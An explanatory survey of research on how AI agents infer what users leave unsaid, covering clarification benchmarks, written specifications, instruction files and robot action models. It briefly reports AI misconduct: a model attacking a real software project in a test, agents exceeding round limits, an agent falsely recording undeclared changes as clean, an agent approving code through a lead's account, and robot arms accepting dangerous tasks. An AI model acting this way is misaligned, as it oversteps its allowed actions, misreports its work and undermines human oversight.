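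Unless encouraged to, the models almost never asked questions. When told it could ask about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 44% of the vague reports and asked needless ones about 8% of the full reports. When told that questions were critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Other models responded less usefully to encouragement. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any questions, and Llama 3.1 70B, under moderate encouragement, asked questions about 95% of the full reports.

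When the researchers required the models to ask questions, performance on the vague reports rose by up to 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of the success it had with full reports. Because it searched the code before asking, it needed about four questions per task to learn roughly what Qwen 3 Coder learned with six.

These models are now old. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version on models from early 2026 in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed or muddled three to five facts in each of 300 tasks and gave the agent a tool for asking a person questions. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The results for database queries were as follows.

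| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On programming tasks where models had to ask for missing details, none solved more than 9.4% of the tasks or asked about more than 36.2% of the missing details. The two GPT models mostly guessed. Gemini asked far more often, but nearly two thirds of its database questions were about details that weren't missing, and a real colleague would soon tire of such questions.

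The success rates are low partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without the missing facts. An agent that missed one of four gaps would normally fail, so the share of gaps it asked about is a fairer measure than its success rate.

In one of their side experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Most of the gaps became visible only once the work had begun, so a round of questions at the start would have missed them. This fits Suchman's account of plans better than it fits a mandate signed in advance.

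The researchers also trained a model with 32 billion weights, small by current standards, rewarding it for asking about information that was really missing and little else. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks, and what it learned on one kind of task carried over to the other.

The newest models still don't get everything right, even when they are required to ask questions first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent must question a simulated client, then build the software with no further help. GPT-6 Astra delivered working software for 67% of the jobs, Claude Opus 5 for 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 for 60%.

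In a separate run, the same agents answered questions about what the client wanted, and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%. With about five questions per job, the wrong answers could be enough for a misunderstanding in more than half of the jobs. Misread requirements could therefore explain many of the failures, though ordinary programming mistakes could too. Across the nine models in the study, those that understood the client better also delivered more working software.

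The real conversations behind these jobs suggest that asking questions early is still worthwhile. When a client revealed requirements that the original request had left out, on average 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation. A human freelancer who has done similar jobs presumably has some idea of what to ask before opening any files.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list the possible readings of a request and answer each one instead of asking the user which they meant. This works well for replies, but an agent taking actions would still have to ask. It can't, for example, both delete all photos over five years old and keep all those under ten.

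### How fast the models are improving

The fairest way to measure progress is to compare an older and a newer model from the same company on the same test.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAgentSafety*, unsafe behaviour | GPT-4o: 65.8% | GPT-5: 52.6% |
| *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, mistaken permission | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 76.9% | Gemini 3 Flash: 20.9% |
| *Implicit Intelligence*, scenarios passed | GPT-4.1: 18.5% | GPT-5: 44.9% |
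| *Implicit Intelligence*, scenarios passed | GPT-5: 44.9% | GPT-5.2: 33.7% |
| *SWE-Clar*, jobs completed | GPT-5.6 Sol: 57.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 67.0% |

Lower is better in the first two rows and higher in the others. Four of the five comparisons show an improvement. The exception is GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1, which came between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, did even worse, at 20.5%. The choice of scenarios may have contributed to this, since a scenario was more likely to be kept if one of the models used for the selection had failed it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tried to keep this from affecting any one model much more than the others, and they conclude that inferring what users leave unsaid depends more on what developers train for than on general capability. That explanation for such a large drop seems right to me, or at least nothing in the other tests contradicts it.

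The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is uncertain because, with only 100 jobs, the margins of error overlap. None of these tests includes both a model from 2025 and one from late 2026, so they are much better evidence of the direction of change than of its speed.

### What a model registers but doesn't act on

In some of these failures, the model may recognize that the question is ambiguous but not say so. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compares how models answer ambiguous questions with how they respond when a researcher asks whether the questions are ambiguous. Models can often identify the ambiguity when asked directly, but when they answer as usual, they often give one best guess without mentioning the other readings. They are even less likely to mention them when given background documents.

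Researchers have also looked for signs of ambiguity inside the network. While a model reads a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a set of weights w and a constant b, chosen so that

w·h + b

comes out positive for ambiguous questions and negative for clear ones. If the probe also works on questions it wasn't fitted to, the information is present in that layer. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) applies this method to two sets of questions and traces the signal to a small number of individual neurons.

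A probe can't show that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers change the model's internal activations, replacing h with h + αv, where v is the direction associated with ambiguity and α sets the size of the change. They then see whether the model behaves differently, for example by declining to answer. If it hesitates only when researchers make this change, the signal wasn't governing its behaviour before. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) finds such a direction by having a model judge sentences like "We reached the bank", and steers along it to try to make the model's stated confidence more accurate.

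The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) ends with the answer "Mostly Not". If that also holds for users' wishes, examining a model's hidden states would tell a developer little more than asking the model a separate question, which is much easier.

The signal also depends on which readings the model can produce. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a given model can produce. If a request has three valid readings and the model produces only one, the model has no uncertainty between readings, and no probe for ambiguity would reveal the two it missed.

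Even a perfect ambiguity detector would miss much of what the user wants. It could detect that "the old photos" has several possible meanings, but not that this user wants to keep her wedding album.

A model that correctly judges an action to be harmful may still take it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. Better inference would not fix this problem, because the model could already give the right answer.

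## Does a written record improve results in software?

Current models miss much of what users leave unsaid, but a written record wouldn't necessarily help them. Someone has to supply the missing details first, usually by answering questions, and a model might do just as well if it received those answers as ordinary text rather than as a record.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a researcher questions some users, turns their answers into a structured record, and finds that an agent with the record does better than one with only the original request. The answers might explain the whole gain. To find out, the researcher would have to run the same model on the same tasks in three ways, or arms:

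1. The agent gets only the request.
2. The agent gets the request and the user's answers in plain text.
3. The agent gets the request and the same answers in a structured record, and a separate program checks its work against the record.

If the request were to remove duplicates from a list, the agent in the second arm would also read "drop any number that appears more than once". In the third arm, it would get Lahiri's two checkable lines, and a program would test its results against them. If the success rates in the three arms were 50%, 70% and 75%, the answers would account for 20 points of the gain, and the record and checker would account for 5.

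A failed check usually gives the agent another try, so the second arm needs as many attempts as the third. The researcher also has to grade the results against what the user wanted, not just against the record. Otherwise the third arm has an unfair advantage, as MechStyle did when its designers graded it with the kind of test it had optimised for. A fourth arm, with the record but no checker, would show whether the format alone helps. Nobody seems to have published a trial with all four arms, but several studies cover some of them.

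### How TiCoder uses a person's answers

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied TiCoder, the system that asks users about inputs on which plausible programs disagree. The user describes a function in a sentence or two. A language model then writes a set of candidate programs and a set of possible tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test scores

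min(p, f) / max(p, f).

A test that 50 programs pass and 50 fail scores 1, and it will halve the list whatever the user answers. A test that 90 pass and 10 fail scores 0.11. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test to confirm or reject, then discards the programs that conflict with her answer. It can then repeat this with another test.

In one example, the user wants a function that recognises two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder asks whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". She says no, so TiCoder removes the programs that allow three groups. The tests she approves stay with the finished code, where they can catch later mistakes. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) reports that an earlier version of TiCoder, tested with simulated users, needed fewer than two questions on average to find a test that matched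 the intent.

Fakhoury and colleagues also tried the method on 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. Each person did three short tasks, choosing the correct program from five suggestions or deciding that none was correct. Without TiCoder, they were right 40% of the time. When they first judged two tests as right or wrong, this rose to 84%, and they found the work less demanding. When they had to supply the correct output themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on 40%.

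The rise from 40% to 84% is large, but it compares the first arm of the three-arm test with a mixture of the other two. The tests helped participants understand the task, and the participants' answers also removed one or two wrong programs, leaving fewer to judge. The study also measured how well people recognised correct code, while the three-arm test would measure how well an agent wrote it.

Another experiment by Fakhoury and colleagues comes closer to comparing the second and third arms. They gave GPT-4 two sets of short Python exercises, MBPP and HumanEval. In some runs they included the exercises' own tests in the prompt, and in others they used TiCoder with a simulated user who always answered correctly.

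| What GPT-4 had | Correct on MBPP | Correct on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 67.1% | 60.7% |
| The request and one test as text | 78.3% | 65.3% |
| The request and all the tests as text | 80.9% | 70.4% |
| One TiCoder question, with the answer used to discard programs | 81.6% | 76.1% |

The last row isn't a fair comparison with the others, because TiCoder chose from 100 programs and used different tests. In the third row, the prompt included the same tests that decided whether a program was correct, and GPT-4 still failed them on 19% of the MBPP exercises and 30% of the HumanEval ones.

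The study also reports that when GPT-4 had all the tests, at least one of its five attempts was correct 91.6% of the time on MBPP and 87.0% on HumanEval. A simple program could have run the tests on all five attempts and kept one that passed. Compared with picking an attempt at random, this would have added about 11 percentage points on MBPP and 17 on HumanEval, with no new information from the user. This is good evidence for checking attempts against a record, but only if the record includes everything the grader tests.

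These results are out of date because GPT-4 wrote each program without running it, whereas a current coding agent can run any tests in its instructions. An agent in the second arm would therefore get some of the checker's benefit without a separate program.

### Finding bugs from documentation

A system can also build a record from existing text, without asking the user questions. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023), two language models read comments describing Java code and wrote postconditions, which are conditions that must hold when the code finishes. One comment, for a function that wraps text, gave the maximum number of characters per line. GPT-4 turned this into a check that no line exceeded the limit, and the check exposed a real bug.

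The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of past faults in Java projects, each with a faulty and a corrected version of the code. A condition caught a bug if the corrected version satisfied it in every test and the faulty version violated it. Across two models and two kinds of prompt, the conditions caught 64 of 525 bugs (12%). The best single pairing of model and prompt caught 47 (9%).

Newer models do much better. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) used a larger set of 726 Defects4J bugs, and its 2026 version reports that GPT-5.5 caught 233 of them, or 32.1%.

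In the same study, GPT-4o caught 57 bugs with a single bare condition and 88 with a record that had separate fields for values before and after the code ran. The fields help with bugs such as one in a function that should move a position marker forward when it reads a quoted string. A program can check that movement only if it has stored the old position. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the fields may not explain the whole gain, but the result is some evidence that structure helps when a checker needs it.

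Developers looking for unknown bugs shouldn't expect to catch a third of them, because the researchers asked for conditions on the code that the later fix had changed, and their test suites included tests that reproduced each bug. The documentation also has to mention the correct behaviour. A smaller model that Zhang and colleagues trained caught none of the 39 bugs involving input and output streams, mostly because nobody had written down the rule that the code broke.

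### Trials of specification-first tools

In specification-first programming, a developer and an AI system write down the requirements, the design and a list of tasks before an agent writes any code. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro work this way. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) reports that the practice barely existed before 2025 and has since spread to more than 70,000 projects on GitHub.

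There is much less evidence on whether these tools help than their popularity suggests. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 engineers, which was not meant as a controlled experiment. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined nine projects or parts of projects they had carried out with their own specification-first method, also without a comparison group. Lahiri points out that Spec Kit's specifications are informal, so a program can't check code against them. Studies of such a tool can therefore show, at best, whether a written record helps without automatic checking.

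*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of two ways for agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that they could run but not read. In one, an agent started on the task directly. In the other, a first agent tried out the program and wrote a specification, and a second agent wrote the code from that specification.

Across 200 programs, the specification raised GPT-5.5's average test pass rate from 59.0% to 65.1%. The share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%. The other three models improved too, but costs rose by 48% to 130%.

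Part of this gain must come from extra information. The first agent explored more of the original program's behaviour than an agent working alone did, so the specification contained facts that the agents in the other group never had. The record probably also helped as a memory aid. In one run without it, GPT-5.5 read a full list of the program's function groups at its fourth step but never mentioned six of the groups again. Its code lacked all six, and 126 tests failed.

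Chen and colleagues also compared specification formats on 50 of the programs, using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The average score was 55.9% without a specification, 60.7% with one in whatever form the agent chose, 61.7% with one in the more formal OpenSpec format, and 62.6% with one using six set headings. Most of the gain came from having any specification. The most formal version didn't score highest, and with 50 programs the differences between formats could easily be chance.

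A much shorter record can greatly reduce how often an agent goes beyond a request. Abdo and Brom cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues in which a coding agent got the same harmless requests with and without a block of text listing what it was and wasn't allowed to do. The agent went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs without the block and in none with it. Because the block told the agent where the limits were, Qu and colleagues warn that such a test can't show whether an agent would have worked them out itself.

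### Instruction files for coding agents

Many projects keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents about the code and how to work on it. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help. They ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and on 300 tasks from well-known projects that had none. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate, and those written by developers raised it by 2.4% on average. Neither change was statistically significant. Both kinds of file raised costs by about 20%.

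The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, but this rarely changed whether they solved the problem.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result with newer models. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while OpenAI's Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. But the near misses suggest why the files didn't help. In one, the agent's code was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but instead it retried after a failure. No fact about the project would have prevented that poor design choice.

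These null results give reason to doubt that general advice makes an agent more capable, but they are weaker evidence about records of intent. Gloaguen and colleagues had rewritten the tasks from the 12 projects to be detailed and precise, so a file could add little about what the user wanted. They also graded only whether the code passed its tests. A developer who asks an agent to use uv may care about that even if the code works equally well without it, and the files did succeed in getting agents to follow such instructions.

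### Wrong and outdated records

A model can write the record incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues had their small model write conditions for 500 randomly chosen pieces of code, and 84 of the conditions (16.8%) raised false alarms because they were wrong or too strict. In another case, the documentation specified that an empty input should give an empty result. The model stated this correctly early in its reasoning, but more than 3,000 tokens (pieces of text) later, it wrote a condition requiring the opposite.

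Even a correct record goes out of date. According to *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), Kiro's specifications are deleted once a feature is finished, and Spec Kit's usually stay on the branch where the work began. An old record does little harm if nobody consults it again, but it does more if agents still follow it. Abdo and Brom cite a study of 320 runs with Claude Code and Codex, in which the agents had to choose between an outdated instruction file and how the existing code worked. Unless an instruction corrected them, they followed the file in 90.1% of those choices.

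A record can also become outdated within a single task. In Abdo and Brom's method, each task lists the files it may change. After each group of tasks, the main agent compares the project folder with an earlier inventory to find changes that no task declared. It reported such changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most came from Abdo and Brom's own requests during the work or from other software on the computer. The agent had often done what its users wanted, but the list was outdated because they had asked for something new.

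### Records that agents don't follow

Chen and colleagues examined 50 of the tests that their agents' programs had failed. In 52% of them, the specification was correct and the code didn't follow it. In another 30% the specification was wrong or too vague, and in 10% it left out the behaviour being tested. A better record would have fixed fewer than half of the failures. A program that compared the code with the specification might have caught many of the rest, but the second agent didn't have one.

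Agents also break rules about how they work. ANCHOR, another test that Abdo and Brom cite, sets rules about, for example, which files to change and what to report. The best system met 70.1% of the individual requirements, but it met all of a task's requirements in only 19.0% of tasks. In a separate experiment, an agent whose instructions set a limit of 30 rounds continued for 67.

Putting a check in the instructions doesn't solve this if the agent carries out the check itself. Abdo and Brom's main agent was supposed to stop whenever it found an undeclared change, but did so in only four of the 11 cases. It also recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. The agents that did the individual tasks behaved better, and left only one undeclared change in the project folder. An ordinary program could have compared the inventories and stopped the work every time, although it would have interrupted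 Abdo and Brom whenever they changed their minds.

### Approval without reading

Researchers have measured this failure less directly than the others. The TiCoder study gives some reason for optimism about small questions. In one task, both proposed tests were wrong, and everyone who had to judge them rejected them. But people may agree too easily when the answer is less obvious. When people were asked for the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from zero, everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed the mistake if the system had proposed 3. If a user approves a wrong answer like this, TiCoder discards every correct program.

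Longer documents contain more that people can overlook. In four of Abdo and Brom's projects, a reviewing agent found a serious defect in 15 of the 20 plans and specifications it checked for the first time. If the reviewer was right, someone who approved those drafts without reading them would have accepted a serious defect in three-quarters of them.

Sometimes no person approves the work. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. For 71 of the 263 changes accepted under this rule, the only approval came from an AI agent using the technical lead's account. Requiring approval on a screen that the agent can't operate, as AP2 does for mandates, would have blocked those approvals, but the technical lead could still have approved the same changes without reading them.

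## What the evidence from robots shows

In software, checking an agent's work against a record helps partly because the agent can then try again. A robot that has put the wrong thing in an oven may not get a second try. Some researchers therefore think robots need explicit representations even if coding agents can work without them. Others train one network to do the whole job and expect it to improve with more data, as language models did.

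### Two bowls on a counter

Suppose a woman asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave and heat it. There are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. She means the plastic one, since metal can spark in a microwave.

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It takes an image of bowls on a counter and the user's instruction, produces a short movement, then repeats the process with a new image. It doesn't have to record which bowl it has selected, so the user finds out when the robot's arm reaches for one.

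In a layered system, one model writes down a goal, such as "plastic bowl in the microwave, door shut", and a list of steps. A program checks the steps against rules, such as a ban on microwaving metal, and then a second model carries out the steps. The woman can correct the goal before the robot moves, and the program can reject a plan that uses the metal bowl. Both designs can also limit speed and force, but a robot could stay within those limits and still microwave the wrong bowl.

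The layered system's checks are only as reliable as its information about the kitchen. If its vision software labels the metal bowl as plastic, the goal looks right to her and the plan passes the checks. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab for robot safety, point out that a program can't verify anything about the physical world until another fallible AI system has turned that world into data.

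Google's robots already combine the two designs. A reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model produces the movements (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A newer action model followed in November, and Parada calls it the company's most capable (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). In such a system, a good plan is useful only if the action model carries out each step as planned.

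### Whether words steer the movement

Many researchers test action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the arm picked up the salad dressing anyway. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood.

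*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested robot models by changing seven things one at a time, including the lighting, the camera angle and the wording of the instruction. Moving the camera or the arm's starting position could cut success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction lowered success by about 25 points on average, one of the smaller drops, but this may be because some models made little use of the instruction. With the instruction removed altogether, a leading model, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the soup.

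The test itself is part of the explanation. In most LIBERO scenes, the picture is enough to identify the task the model learned there, so the model has little need for the words. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Group of tasks | Success with the instruction | Success with no instruction |
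|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Goal | 98.0% | 10.2% |
| Long | 92.4% | 71.6% |

The Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so only the instructions distinguish them. π0.5 succeeded 98% of the time with the instruction and 10% without it, so it was clearly using the instruction. Action models can therefore learn to use instructions when their training makes them necessary.

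Fang and colleagues also wrote 50 new tasks that were possible in the familiar scenes. π0.5 did the new task in 13.2% of runs and the old one in 60.9%. On one group of these tasks, its success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4% when the researchers removed the old task's object from the scene. So it often had the skill to follow the instruction but failed to do so when the familiar object was present.

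Their remedy compares two movements, the one the model would make with the instruction and the one it would make from the picture alone. It then exaggerates the difference:

movement = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀),

where a₀ is the movement without words, a₁ is the movement with them, and ω is a number the engineer sets. Suppose the arm would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 6 cm to the left with it. The words account for 4 cm to the right. If ω is 3, the arm moves 2 cm to the right. The better of two versions of this method raised π0.5's success on the new tasks to 21.7%, which is a real gain but still leaves nearly four failures in five.

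Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond one model or set of tasks. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 kitchen tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0, the predecessor of π0.5, still succeeded 26% of the time when every instruction was replaced with a phrase like "do something", but only 2% of the time on the Goal tasks.

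A word can also have a strong effect for the wrong reason. According to *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 was right every time an instruction gave a position, but only 5% of the time when it gave a colour, where guessing would have scored 50%. The model had learned to treat "red" as a cue to move down, even when the red object was at the top.

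The newest results are a little better but hard to interpret. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions given to π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured how the models' predicted movements changed. For both models, the movements changed a lot when "left" became "right" or the instruction was removed, but much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't there, which is a reason to worry about the woman's bowls. The experiment shows that the words influenced the predictions, but it didn't test whether the models interpreted them correctly.

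In October 2026, *RoboSeed* reported that a recent model, ABot-M0, succeeded on 83.9% of the reworded LIBERO-Plus tasks without extra training. A model could get that score either by understanding many wordings or by ignoring them all.

### Correcting a robot while it moves

A person who sees a robot arm going wrong will probably say something like "lower" or "by the handle". Such a correction changes how the robot should do the task without changing the task itself. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether action models can use such corrections.

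The researchers collected videos of runs in which a simulated robot had failed and gave them to a model, which wrote a correction for each. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections matched what had gone wrong. The researchers then repeated each run from the same starting point, adding either the correction or a reversed version with, for example, "higher" in place of "lower". They also tried running the robot again with different random noise and no correction.

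Across 390 failed runs of three general-purpose models, the plain retry succeeded 28.2% of the time, the correction 12.8% and the reversed correction 11.8%. The retry had an advantage because the runs with corrections kept the random noise that had led to the first failure. It is fairer to compare the two kinds of correction, and the correction succeeded only slightly more often than its reverse. Two models designed to follow instructions better did no better overall, recovering 6.8% of their failures with the correction and 3.4% with the reversed correction.

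Park and colleagues also tried adding a second model that monitored the robot and advised it as it worked. When the monitor gave advice only after detecting a problem, the general-purpose models' average success barely changed, from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it described every next step, success fell to 56.5%. The second model was small, and some of its advice may have been poor, but the experiment with reversed corrections suggests that better advice wouldn't have helped much.

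This is a serious problem for layered systems. A checker that detects the arm reaching for the metal bowl can stop it, but sending the action model the correction "the other bowl" may not work. Many designers avoid the problem by limiting the planner to a fixed set of commands they have trained the action model on. The planner can then steer the action model reliably, but only in ways the designers anticipated.

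The cause may be the training data. A typical recording of a robot task has a single instruction, so the words stay the same while the arm approaches, grasps and lifts. When Park and colleagues trained models on descriptions of each part of the movement, the arms moved in the direction given in a correction about 84% of the time, compared with 53% after ordinary training and 50% by chance. But this training didn't consistently help the robots complete their tasks, and none of the models reliably passed a harder test, in which the robot had to take a specified path around a transparent barrier or hold an object by a particular part. All of these models were publicly available and tested in simulation, and the best commercial ones may do better.

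### Recognising danger

A planner that correctly understands what its user wants also needs some physical common sense. If she asks it to clear the hall and her walking frame is there, she won't think to say that the frame should stay within reach. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) asked language models to assess possible robot tasks and found that models accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. The models are old now, but the example shows how an ordinary-sounding movement can seriously harm a particular person.

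Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test this kind of judgement. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which draws on reports from American emergency departments. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to predict which injury is likely, how bad it could be, and whether a proposed action would help. People labelled the right answers, and the researchers dropped cases where the labellers disagreed. The benchmark has 319 written cases, 287 short generated videos, and 164 pictures paired with a limit on what the robot can do.

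GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of September 2025, named the likely injury in 92.3% of the written cases on average. The top models were right about the effect of an action only 74% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 points lower on video than on text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment someone could prevent the injury was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, which is a long time when a child is about to swallow a pill.

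The picture test is the most relevant to written records. It gives the model an explicit limit, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and asks it to point to the objects it can safely lift. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had the rule in writing, but had to judge from a picture how heavy each object was or whether it would slip from the gripper. An ordinary program enforcing the same rule would need the same judgement, unless the arm had a sensor that measured the load as it began to lift.

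*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole tasks, using 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards. It checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right time, as well as how the task ends. Alt and colleagues note that making agents reason about safety before acting reduced the danger but made them substantially worse at the tasks.

Google's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, shifts the test from recognising danger to acting on it. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the benchmark measures four abilities: refusing tasks that break the robot's limits, stopping when a person comes too close or hardware fails, not giving the action model tasks it probably can't do, and asking a person when an instruction or a scene is unclear. Parada says Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the company's safest robotics model so far at following limits and noticing people nearby.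 Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5's ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Even a perfect record of what the user wants doesn't prevent harm if the user wants to cause it. In September 2026 the group Robocurve gave three AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, control of real robot arms and asked them to do five deliberately dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. Some limits therefore have to come from people other than the user.

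### Asking when more than one action is plausible

A single question would resolve the ambiguity in the woman's request. An engineer who wants a robot to ask whenever its planner seems unsure needs a way to decide how much uncertainty warrants a question, and a language model's stated confidence may be wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called KnowNo, and much of the later work on robots' questions builds on it.

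The planner first writes several possible next actions, such as picking up the plastic bowl or the metal one, plus an option for anything not on the list. It then gives each a probability. KnowNo doesn't assume that these probabilities are accurate. It uses a set of N past cases in which people have marked the right action, and for each case it calculates a score,

s = 1 − (the probability the planner gave to the right action).

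A high score means the planner was badly wrong. The engineer chooses an acceptable error rate ε and puts the N scores in order. The threshold q is the score in position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In a new case, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If it keeps exactly one, it acts, and otherwise it asks.

With 99 past cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75. The robot then keeps every action with a probability of at least 0.25. If the planner gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one she means. If she had said "the plastic bowl" and the planner gave it 0.93, the robot would go ahead without asking.

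KnowNo guarantees a probability of at least 1 − ε that the right action is among those the robot keeps. The proof assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the order. The chance that it is no higher than the score in position k is therefore at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε. If the user answers correctly and the robot can carry out the action, the robot will do the right thing at least that often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores the whole sequence by its least certain step, so the guarantee covers the whole task and doesn't shrink with each step.

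This method works even if the planner is badly calibrated, though the robot will then ask more often. It doesn't work if new cases differ from the old ones. A threshold set using past cases from kitchens with only plastic bowls would be unreliable in a kitchen with metal ones. People may also change how they phrase requests once they get used to the robot.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. Suppose 5% of requests involve hot liquids. A robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet a 90% target if it got about 94.7% of the rest right. An engineer could set a separate threshold for hot liquids, but would need enough past cases involving them.

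Very low error rates need enormous amounts of data. Position k exists only if k is no larger than N, which requires

N ≥ 1/ε − 1.

For an error rate of one in a million, KnowNo needs 999,999 labelled cases. With fewer, no threshold is high enough, so the robot has to ask every time. KnowNo is therefore better suited to preventing mistakes like fetching the wrong drink than to preventing the worst accidents.

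Later methods mostly try to reduce needless questions or combine KnowNo with rules. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac have the planner look up explanations of why people chose safe actions in similar cases and reason from them before it gives its probabilities. This makes the right action stand out more, so the robot keeps fewer alternatives. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of threshold to a robot whose overall task is written in temporal logic. The formula fixes the order of the jobs, and the robot asks for help when it is unsure how to do the next one.

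### Planners bound by rules

A robot that asks for help only when its uncertainty passes a threshold can still confidently do something forbidden. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2024), Yang, Raman and colleagues put a separate rule-checker between a language model and the robot. A person states a ban in ordinary words, a language model translates it into temporal logic, and an expert can check the translation. The checker blocks any action that would break a rule and sends the reason back to the language model, which makes a new plan.

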